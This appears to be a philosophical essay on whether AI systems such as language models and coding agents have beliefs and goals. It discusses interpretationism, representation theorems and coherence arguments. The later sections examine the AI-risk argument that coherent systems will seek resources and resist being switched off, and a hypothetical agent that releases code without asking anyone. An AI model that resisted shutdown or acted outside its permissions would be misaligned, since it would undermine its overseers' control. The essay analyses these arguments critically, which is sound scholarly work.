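Sceptics will object that describing the model as understanding the question already credits it with a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that people learn about one another's minds through observations like these, without examining anyone's brain. This reply has some force, but we also know that other people are built as we are. Developers trained the network on text by people who answer questions, so it might produce the answers without the mental states that people have. Even if every step of the argument holds, the resulting goals are modest. A system that tells someone the capital of France would have the goal of answering that question. It doesn't follow that it has any goal that outlasts the conversation, and arguments about advanced AI usually concern lasting goals.

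In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they look for both rather than relying on good answers alone. In a 2024 preprint, they added that having both would be enough. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have stable enough dispositions.

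Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 tended to make higher offers after playing the responder, which suggests that it was adjusting its strategy, but GPT-4's offers did not change. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they break a task into parts and revise their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that users set these agents' goals, that each session starts without memory of the last, and that training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The point about users seems weak, since an employee can have a goal that her manager gave her. Lack of memory matters less for agents that keep written records of what they have seen and planned.

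Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or the differences might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, with the model sometimes saying things it does not believe.

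Both replies could work, but they make it easy to defend any interpretation. Whenever a model's behaviour changed, we could say that a new agent had appeared or that a hidden goal explained the change. The power test limits this. A separate agent has to last long enough for us to predict some of what it does, and we have to be able to predict from the goal of pleasing the user which users will get which answers.

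### Knowledge spread across a network

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, 1990) argues that ordinary talk of beliefs assumes something that neural networks may lack. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails, wants to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. If she goes there, we ordinarily think she might have gone only because of the e-mails, even though she had the other reason too. So we treat beliefs as separate items, some of which can help cause an action while others play no part in it.

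To show how a system could store information without such items, they trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network stored the sentences together in one set of weights, and no identifiable part of it was the belief that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs", they found nothing common to the two sets of weights that might count as that belief. They conclude that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily think of them. The argument seems to apply directly to language models, which also store what they learn across their weights.

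Interpretationists can reply that beliefs do not have to be separate items. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the view requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour, but not an internal counterpart for each belief. Why Alice went to the office then depends on what she would have done in other circumstances. If she would still have gone had her assistant been away, but would have stayed at home had the e-mail server been down, she went because of the e-mails. If either reason would have been enough on its own, an interpretationist has to say that there may be no fact about which belief she acted on, and many people will find that hard to accept.

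Later experiments also suggest that a network can store information diffusely and still form separable states when it uses that information. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from the network's activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside it. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein report that outputs do depend on such states. If Lee is right about coherence, we should look for it among these active states rather than in the weights. But the probe found something like a map of the board,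 so the result answers Ramsey, Stich and Garon better for beliefs than for desires.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and types the next line. If the programmers base the replies on what their Aunt Bertha would say, the machine will seem to have her opinions and plans. Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. If he is right, a system can behave as though it had coherent beliefs and desires without having either.

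Nobody could build Block's machine. If the person typing chose from only 1,000 remarks at each of thirty turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't answer Block, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable machine can refute such a claim. But the numbers matter for real networks, which have far too few weights to store every conversation. If a network copes well with very many new conversations, it must be using something they have in common. The Othello researchers tested for this by removing from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The network played those games just as well as the others.

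Interpretationists can respond to the imaginary machine in two ways, which *AI Wellbeing* borrows from the philosopher William Child. A pure interpretationist thinks that anything interpretable as having beliefs has them, so she has to accept that the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs. A supplemented interpretationist adds background conditions, and one of these could be that the behaviour does not come from a stored list of replies. That condition rules out Block's machine, but it makes a system's internal workings relevant after all, which brings the view close to Goldstein and Levinstein's.

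### Whether interpretation is too cheap

*AI Wellbeing* also notes that some pure versions of interpretationism might attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers. Dennett raises a similar worry about a lectern. We could correctly predict that it will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the interpretation adds no predictive power. Likewise, saying that a balance scale "wants the heavier parcel" predicts nothing more than saying that it tips towards the heavier parcel. Treating a chess program as a rational agent does help us predict its behaviour, because calculating its next move from its code takes enormous effort, while anyone who knows the game can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

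List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's later definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". List observes that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. A Martian who could instantly calculate a chess program's moves would not need the idea that it wants to win. It would be odd if the program therefore had a goal for us but not for him. List prefers to ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent.

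Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests another answer, that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a program chooses between every pair of ten drinks, which makes 45 choices. If the choices are transitive, one ranking of the drinks reproduces them all. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so specifying one takes about 22 yes-or-no answers, compared with 45 to list the choices separately. The shorter description is available to the Martian too, even if he doesn't need it.

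Some interpretationists accept that goals are easy to have. Lederman and Mahowald stress that their view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and that this doesn't imply consciousness or intelligence. But if goals are this easy to have, we learn less from hearing that a system has one. For example, if a thermostat wants the room to be cool, that desire gives us no reason to expect it to close the blinds.

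### Goals by degree

The drinks example also shows that an interpretation can survive some incoherence. Suppose the program reverses its choice between the first and third drinks in its ranking. It now prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so its choices are cyclic. But the ranking still correctly predicts 44 of the 45 choices, and the ranking plus one exception is still shorter than a list of all the choices. If every choice had instead been made by tossing a coin, there would usually be no description much shorter than the list. By this standard, a system's preferences become less definite as exceptions accumulate, rather than disappearing with the first cycle.

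If having a goal depends on how well attributing it predicts behaviour, goals come in degrees. Dennett imagines gradually improving a thermostat by giving it more ways to sense and heat the room, and he thinks there is no single moment at which it begins really to represent the world. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view similarly allows artificial systems to be borderline believers. A language model might therefore have a fairly definite goal while repairing software and hardly any goal in casual conversation.

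Davidson's argument still implies a minimum level of coherence, although no one has put a number on it. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind. Young children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because of an imaginary friend, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs and desires. But the tears make sense once we know about the friend. If nothing we could learn about a network made sense of its failures in this way, the failures would be evidence that it had no beliefs or desires. Coherence above the minimum isn't enough for a goal, since the scale never violates transitivity and has no goals.

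### Whether a norm could create goals

If the interpretationists are right, a norm of coherence can't give a system its goals, because the norm applies only to systems that already have beliefs and desires. A network below the minimum coherence needed for these attitudes has nothing for the norm to govern, so it is arational. Only a network above the minimum could be irrational, if its attitudes conflict. Similarly, measuring length requires transitivity, but that requirement doesn't make objects rigid, and a piece of elastic isn't defective for having no definite length.

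If training made a network's behaviour fit together across a wide enough range of circumstances, an interpretationist would say that the network had come to have goals, while someone who requires internal representations would want to look inside first. They might still agree about what to look for. Suppose two networks pass all the same tests, one because it represents an outcome and works out how to reach it, the other because it has learned thousands of separate habits. In a situation that none of those habits covers, the first may still reach the outcome, but the second probably won't. An interpretationist can accept this difference, since the pattern she is interpreting includes what a system would do in new situations. But the tests so far don't reveal it, so even she has a reason to examine the networks' internals.

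## What consistent behaviour reveals about beliefs and goals

Lewis and Dennett work out what a system believes and wants from what it does. Representation theorems make this method exact by showing that any choices meeting certain conditions look like those of someone maximising expected utility. But even perfectly consistent choices can fit very different beliefs and desires, so we can't work out a network's beliefs and goals from its choices alone.

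### Two representation theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which offer known chances of various outcomes, such as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of juice. It starts from a preference relation, which records which lottery in each pair the agent prefers, or whether it is indifferent. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes four conditions on this relation. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of preference when the chances change slightly. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change the preference between them. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice.

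If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where L(ω) is the chance that L gives the outcome ω. We can build u from the choices themselves. Let tea have utility 1 and juice 0. If the agent is indifferent between coffee for certain and the lottery with a 70% chance of tea, coffee has utility 0.7. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, as the fixed points of a temperature scale are, so we can multiply all the utilities by a positive number or add a constant without changing anything.

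This theorem takes an agent's preferences as input, and the utility function summarises them. An agent that meets the conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, but it need not store the number 0.7 or calculate anything with it. The theorem also cannot supply preferences to a system that has none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly argues that money-pump and related arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences.

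Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the chances are known. The statistician Leonard Savage instead derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains. His theorem is about acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leaves a person dry if it rains and needlessly burdened if it doesn't. The theorem requires preferences over all such assignments, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the person soaked only in sunshine.

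Savage also requires the agent to compare all acts without cycles. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, only the other states should affect the choice between them. A consequence that is better in one state should be better in the others, and the prize shouldn't affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. The agent must also care about something, and there must be enough states to measure small differences in likelihood. If its preferences meet these conditions, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with a single set of credences and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale.

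The credences an interpreter seems to need are unique only if each consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state.

### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, if utility can depend on the whole history of what a system observes and does. His example is a robot that just twitches. Let h be the history so far and a the robot's next action, and define

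U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

If the robot twitches left, left and right, it scores 3 on U. Any other sequence of three movements would score less, so the robot maximises U perfectly.

The construction needs a small change if the robot's movements affect how long it lasts. Suppose its twitches will tip it off a table and break it after three steps, whereas staying still at the first step would let it go on for ten. By staying still once, the robot would lose one point and gain several. We can fix this by awarding points only until the first departure from the policy.

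Few people would say that this robot has a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed systems as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If we hold one of the robot's arms, it doesn't try to get free or use the other arm instead. We can't use U to predict its next twitch, because we have to know what the robot would do before we can write U down. U is also a worse description by Dennett's standard, because it is longer than saying that the robot twitches.

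Circular trading can also look coherent if we redescribe what the program values. If a program pays a penny to trade its way from tea back to tea, we could say that it values tea that has been round the circle at least a penny more than tea that hasn't. On that description, the trades satisfy its preferences, and it has lost nothing by its own standards.

Shah doesn't conclude that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is empty. Most of the theorem's conditions are about chances, and his example doesn't involve any. We see the robot produce one history, and we can always say it ranks that history first. If we could get it to choose between lotteries over histories, its choices might violate the theorem's independence condition. But the robot twitches whatever we offer it, so it isn't choosing between lotteries.

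### Trading belief against desire

Suppose a coding agent can release a software change without asking anyone. If the change works, the agent gains G, and if the change fails, the agent loses L. With credence p that it will work, releasing is worth more than waiting when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranged, this means that the agent releases the change when

(odds that it works) × (gain ÷ loss) > 1.

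One agent thinks the odds that a software change works are 1:1, and it cares twice as much about the gain from a working release as about the loss from a failed one. A second agent thinks the odds are 4:1 but cares twice as much about the loss, so its ratio of gain to loss is 1:2. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of gain to loss gives 2 for both agents, and both release the change because the product is above 1. If they first see a warning that is four times as likely when the change is faulty, both divide their odds by four, and both wait because the product falls to 0.5.

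A long record of releases could let us tell the two agents apart. If both learned from it that only half of such changes work, the second agent would start releasing fewer, while the first would continue as before. But this assumes that both agents learn from the record as they should. If the second kept releasing changes, it might be ignoring the evidence, or we might have been wrong about what it wanted.

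We could also offer each agent a ticket that pays $1 if the change works. The first should pay up to 50 cents and the second up to 80, provided a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the change works. This condition is called state-independence. Suppose instead that the second agent has to pay for repairs, so a dollar is worth four times as much to it if the change fails. It will then pay at most 50 cents, the same as the first agent, although its credence is still 0.8.

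Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out the general form of the problem. An expected utility adds up p(s)u(x) over the states, where p(s) is the agent's credence in a state s and u(x) is the utility of the consequence x in that state. For any other credences q that are above zero in every state,

p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x)

so we can replace p by q and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate, without changing a single choice. The first coding agent's credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and the second's are 0.8 and 0.2. The scaling factors are therefore 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the change works and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it fails. These turn the first agent's gain of 2 and loss of 1 into a gain of 1.25 and a loss of 2.5, which is the second agent's ratio of 1:2.

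Savage's conditions don't exclude this rescaling. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change which consequences are better in that state, and the change in credences keeps every bet as attractive as before. Stricter conditions on choices can't help, because both descriptions imply the same choices. Baccelli quotes the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, who call state-independence "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts". We could even assign all agents who satisfy Savage's conditions the same credences, spread evenly over a finite list of states, and attribute every difference in their behaviour to what they want.

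Describing consequences more fully, so that "a dollar when there are repairs to pay for" differs from "a dollar when there aren't", doesn't save the assumption that a consequence has the same value in every state. Savage's method requires acts that produce the same consequence in different states, and "a dollar when there are repairs to pay for" can't occur in a state without repairs. We therefore have to argue for the assumption from other knowledge of the agent.

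Baccelli also points out that an agent that gives a state zero credence behaves just like one that considers every consequence in that state equally good. Suppose a system always ignores the possibility of being shut down. It might be certain that nobody will shut it down, or it might not care what happens if somebody does. Developers would want to know which, but they couldn't find out from its choices between acts.

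He thinks desires are easier to identify than beliefs. Except in states the agent ignores, all the rescaled descriptions rank the consequences within each state the same way, and also rank the differences between them the same way. For the coding agents, we would know that both prefer a working release to waiting, and waiting to a failed one. But we still wouldn't know how bad a failure is for either of them compared with how good a success is, which is an important part of what we mean when we ask about a system's goals.

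### When the agent may be making mistakes

Savage's agents always choose well, given what they believe and want, but people and networks often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat a policy as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They also suppose that the interpreter already knows the entire policy, so observing more behaviour can't help.

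A robot vacuum cleaner might vacuum when there is dirt in the open and otherwise stay on its dock, even if there is dirt under the sofa. We would naturally say that it is there to keep the floor clean and overlooks the dirt under the sofa. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that also fit this behaviour, because they fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward for what the robot does | Reward for the other action | What the robot is like |
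|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | It wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | It dislikes everything it does and always chooses wrongly |

Suppose a robot vacuum stays on its dock when there is dirt under the sofa. A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, would stay if staying earned 1 and vacuuming earned 0. An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, would stay if staying earned −1 and vacuuming earned 0. An indifferent planner ignores reward, so it would stay under any reward function. So without assumptions about the planner, a policy places no restriction on what the agent wants.

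Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to learn what people want from what they do. Researchers already knew that such an AI couldn't determine the scale of a person's rewards, which is harmless, and that it might have to watch an optimal agent in many environments. Not knowing how rational the person is causes a worse problem than either of these. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, its shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

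Preferring simpler explanations does not by itself rule out the degenerate pairs, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits a policy contains enough information to work out the policy, because feeding the reward to the planner yields the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to build any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, these lines assign 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest number. All three are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be. This result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a very short program, and there is no settled account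 of which languages are reasonable.

A chess program shows how little a preference for simpler descriptions can help identify a system's goals. The natural description is that the program searches for moves that lead to a win. On the rival, greedy description, the program is rewarded for each move it actually makes. The shortest version of the greedy description may have to include the same search to work out which moves those are. The natural description might then be simpler, but only by a few lines.

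Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people, simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, because a sensible description of a person has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would have to include such details and take sides where people disagree about what is rational, as they do over the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture.

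They also show that we can reverse the sign of the reward and compensate in the planner. If "wants a clean floor and overlooks the sofa" fits the robot, so does "wants a dirty floor and is almost always wrong about how to get one", which is only slightly longer. Lewis could reject the second description, because a desire that the robot acts against nearly all the time gives it no good reason for what it does. But his constraints don't settle whether the robot wants the whole floor clean and makes one mistake, or wants only the open floor clean and makes none.

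Some methods assume that agents usually choose the better action but sometimes slip at random. This works poorly when the mistakes are systematic. Our robot leaves the dirt under the sofa every time, so we would conclude from such a method that it prefers to leave the dirt there. People often agree about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which desires are likely. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Such assumptions work among people but may be much less reliable when applied to a network.

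### Writing a goal as a prediction

In the theorems, beliefs are probabilities and desires are utilities, so they at least look like different kinds of thing. Levine describes a translation between them. It comes from active inference, a mathematical relative of the predictive-processing theories of the brain. In active inference, an agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations, with high probabilities for what the agent would like to observe. We can turn this into a utility function by adding up logarithms over the observations x₁, x₂ and so on:

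u = Σ log g(xₜ)

Suppose g gives a probability of 0.1 to finding the room cold, 0.8 to comfortable and 0.1 to hot. The utilities are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are −2.30, −0.22 and −2.30. If turning on the heater has a 90% chance of making the room comfortable and a 10% chance of making it hot, its expected utility is about −0.43. If leaving the heater off makes cold and comfortable equally likely, its expected utility is about −1.26, so the agent turns the heater on. In active inference, the surprise of an observation is −log g(x), so we can also describe this agent as minimising its expected surprise.

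The translation also works in the other direction. If the utilities are 0 for cold, 2.08 for comfortable and 0 for hot, raising e to each gives 1, 8 and 1, and dividing by their total gives back the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The same steps turn any bounded utility function on observations into a probability distribution.

If researchers found the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 stored in a system, with 0.8 assigned to a comfortable room, they couldn't tell from these alone whether the system expects the room to be comfortable or wants it to be. They would have to see whether the numbers change when the room turns out cold, as a forecast should. An agent that used its own forecasts as its goal would do best to find somewhere dark and quiet, where nothing surprising happens. Active inference usually avoids this by giving the agent a separate goal distribution and making it seek informative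 observations. Predictions and goals are therefore still distinct, because the two distributions do different things even though they are the same kind of mathematical object.

In a base model, the same probability distribution can work like both a belief and a desire. During training, developers adjust the model's probabilities to fit fixed text, much as a belief should fit the world. When the model writes, its probabilities stay fixed and it produces text to fit them, which is closer to how a desire works. It doesn't follow that the model wants to write probable text. Suppose it gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and "tails" 0.4. If it were maximising the probability of its text, it would always write "heads", but when it samples from these probabilities, it writes "tails" about four times in ten.

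The translation applies only to utilities that depend on observations and add up over time, so it doesn't cover every desire. A doctor who wants her patients to be well, and not just to see good test results, cares about something beyond her observations. An active inference agent also values expected information for its own sake, whereas an ordinary expected utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it.

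### Limiting utility to outcomes

One way to respond to the example of the twitching robot is to let utility depend only on outcomes, not on how they came about. If the circular trader cares only about what it ends up holding, and prefers more money to less, it has lost a penny for nothing. The conditions on preferences can then rule out some actual behaviour.

But we need a separate reason to think that a system cares only about outcomes. If we define a coherent agent as one that is good at bringing about future outcomes, it follows that coherent agents have goals, but only because the definition already includes them. A system's training could provide a real reason, and so could pressure to avoid losses, if that pressure changes what the system does.

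The restriction also excludes some desires that we would want to allow, because they depend on how an outcome comes about. A chess player may want to win without cheating, and a developer may want an assistant to leave certain decisions to its user even when the user decides badly. The restriction also still allows some empty descriptions. If every outcome has the same utility, then anything a system does maximises its utility. Savage excludes this case by requiring the agent to prefer some outcomes to others, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow it.

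### Testing in new environments

We can also change a system's circumstances and see whether it still brings about the same outcome. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. An agent that kept the room warm after many such changes would need to keep track of which device does what.

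Levine sets out a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. Suppose a doctor's assistant has to choose between two drugs, and we know that it wants only to cure patients. It thinks drug A cures 90% of patients who have a certain gene and 30% of those who don't, while drug B cures half of everyone. If we vary the proportion of patients with the gene, α, the assistant should switch drugs when

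0.9α + 0.3(1 − α) = 0.5

which gives α = 1/3. By watching where it switches, we learn something about what it takes the drugs to do, and by changing other parts of the environment we can learn the rest. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent that responds optimally to every such change reveals an exact causal model of whatever affects its utility. If it falls slightly short of the optimum, the model is approximate.

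This is an impressive result, but it requires us to know the agent's utility function in advance. Suppose a second assistant thinks that drug A cures everyone with the gene and 40% of those without it, but counts the drug's side effects as a loss of a tenth of a cure. It then values drug A at 0.9 with the gene and 0.3 without it, so it also switches at one third. We can work out its beliefs from these choices if we know its attitude to side effects, or its attitude if we know its beliefs, but we can't work out both from the choices alone.

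In a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, the agent can achieve many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. Its policy reveals how likely its actions are to change the environment in various ways, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps. The experimenters set the goals themselves, so the method again reveals the agent's model of the world rather than its goals.

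Testing a system in new environments still helps us find its goals. A system that reaches the same outcome by new routes is unlike both the thermostat and the twitching robot, and if we guessed the outcome in advance, its success supports our guess. But Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs fit a policy in every state, including unfamiliar ones, so behaviour in new environments can't rule them out without some assumption about the planner.

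### Using evidence about internals

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the interpreter sees only the policy. Developers can also examine a network's internals, which could settle some cases that behaviour leaves open. If the vacuum cleaner has no state that registers dirt under the sofa, it stays on its dock because it can't tell that the dirt is there. If it registers the dirt and stays on the dock anyway, failure to detect the dirt can't be the explanation, although faulty planning might be.

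The coding agents are a harder case, but researchers could look for a state that rises when tests pass and falls when tests fail. They could then alter this state and see whether the agent also changes other decisions that depend on the software working, such as how long to keep a backup. If it did, the state would look more like a belief that the code change works than a desire to release it. To tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.8, researchers would also need to know how strongly the state represents that claim, perhaps by comparing it with the agent's states for claims whose probability it has learned from a long record.

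Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that a causal model can be recovered from what a capable agent does, but it leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents that model. Finding an internal state also doesn't tell us what role it plays. A programmer can make a robot vacuum cleaner behave the same way by having it maximise a reward for clean floors or minimise a cost for dirty ones. Someone who finds a number inside it that rises with the amount of dirt still has to find out whether the robot acts to bring that number down.

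## Whether pressure towards coherence would produce goals

Even if choices alone don't reveal a system's goals, pressures on the system might give it some. An AI system that others can exploit loses money, time or computing power, so its developers, its competitors or the system itself might remove whatever makes it exploitable. Some researchers expect this process to produce systems that consistently pursue goals.

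### The exploitation argument

An early version comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. In a talk the next year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines someone with circular preferences between Memphis, New York and Chicago, who wastes time and energy driving from one to the next even if nobody exploits him. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the argument from Omohundro to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a system must be visibly harming itself if we can't see its behaviour as maximising expected utility. We can set out their shared argument like this:

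1. An advanced AI system has preferences about what happens.
2. If its choices can't be described as maximising expected utility, it is liable to lose resources without gaining anything by its own standards.
3. Training, competition or self-revision will remove such weaknesses from advanced systems.
4. So advanced systems will choose as expected utility maximisers do.
5. Systems that choose in this way will pursue their favoured outcomes across many circumstances, and will usually seek resources and resist being switched off.

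The first premise assumes that the system has preferences. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. The second premise also assumes preferences, because a system with no standards of its own can't do worse by them. The third does too when it relies on self-revision, because a system will revise itself to avoid a loss only if it cares about the loss. The fifth assumes that the preferences are about outcomes rather than, say, performing a certain series of twitches. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off, but this gives it a reason to resist only if it already wants to play chess.

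The argument therefore starts from a system that already has goals of some kind, and at most shows that the system will come to pursue them more consistently. In an exchange with Thornley, Shah says that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed at all. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but that they don't rely on coherence.

### Grace's defence

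Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but thinks people infer too much from it. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. Behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent may still come from conflicting preferences.

Her example is an assistant program that is buying its user a gym membership. It offers $5 a week for the basic membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things, in which case nothing has gone wrong. But suppose it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it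 a reason to change and its makers a similar reason to change it.

Grace also guesses that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed. If a creature has no settled exchange rate between red and blue balls, and values a red one at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, the changes are more likely to settle the rate at twelve than to give it an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The creature will also waste less, just as a driver travelling alone gets further in a chosen direction than two drivers who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats.

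This seems right for a creature that already roughly values red balls. But if we can't work out a system's preferences from its behaviour, we need another way to tell whether the gym program has conflicting preferences or just likes agreeing. Grace compares two parked cars that behave identically, one with a contented couple inside and the other with a couple who can't agree where to go. We understand the difference because we know what it is for a person to want to go to the sea, but we have no equally clear account of what would count as a preference inside a network. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. By that test, anything with preferences already has goals in a weak sense.

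Grace doesn't claim that the force is strong. She notes that it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature without anything like preferences. She and Shah therefore disagree less than they seem to. Her argument is about how weak goals become stronger, and neither of them thinks that coherence alone would give goals to a system that has none.

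### Systems with no preferences, or only fragments of them

A spelling checker might accept both "grey" and "gray" in the same document. If users complain, its developers may change it to accept only one spelling. The checker is then more consistent, but only because its users and developers wanted consistency. The inconsistency was never a loss by the checker's own standards, and removing it doesn't give the checker any desires.

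A system might instead have fragments of preferences. Grace suggests thinking of these as separate criteria for decisions, such as "given X and Y, choose X". Suppose an agent that manages a firm's files has learned to choose cloud storage over a local disk, a local disk over tape, and tape over cloud storage. It keeps copying files from one to the next, which costs the firm money. Reversing any one of the three rules would produce a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different kind of storage at the top, so the pressure to stop the waste doesn't determine which ranking the agent ends up with.

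It isn't even clear that the agent should want to be repaired. If it replaced itself with a successor that ranked cloud storage first, the successor might pay to move files from tape to the cloud, which is paying to make things worse by one of the agent's present rules. Every other repair also goes against one of the rules. Grace doubts that an incoherent creature should always want to reform by its own standards, although she assumes for the sake of argument that it would.

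Preferences that vary with context may not be incoherent. In Grace's example, a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The creature faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because a red ball on Tuesday and a red ball on Wednesday are different things to it. Its owner may still want to change it if he values red balls the same every day.

The same can happen with a coding agent. Suppose it uses three extra hours of computing to finish one project an hour sooner, but refuses to use two extra hours for the same gain on another. The firm could save an hour of computing, with no more delay overall, by speeding up the second project instead of the first. So the firm has a reason to want computing traded for time at the same rate on both projects. The agent has such a reason only if something in it keeps track of the total across both. If a separate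 instance works on each project and cares only about that one, neither instance has lost anything.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

The second premise is doubtful even for systems that clearly have preferences. Thornley examined the theorems cited for it and found that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that if no other policy does at least as well as a given policy in all circumstances and better in some, the given policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

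Shah replies with his own theorem about an agent that has a price for every possible move. If it would pay $2 to go from Chicago to New York and $3 to go on to Memphis, it must demand at least $5 to go back to Chicago. Otherwise someone could profit by sending it round the circle. Thornley accepts the theorem but says it rules out only cycles, which is less than expected utility maximisation requires. Shah agrees that giving the agent a price for every move assumes completeness.

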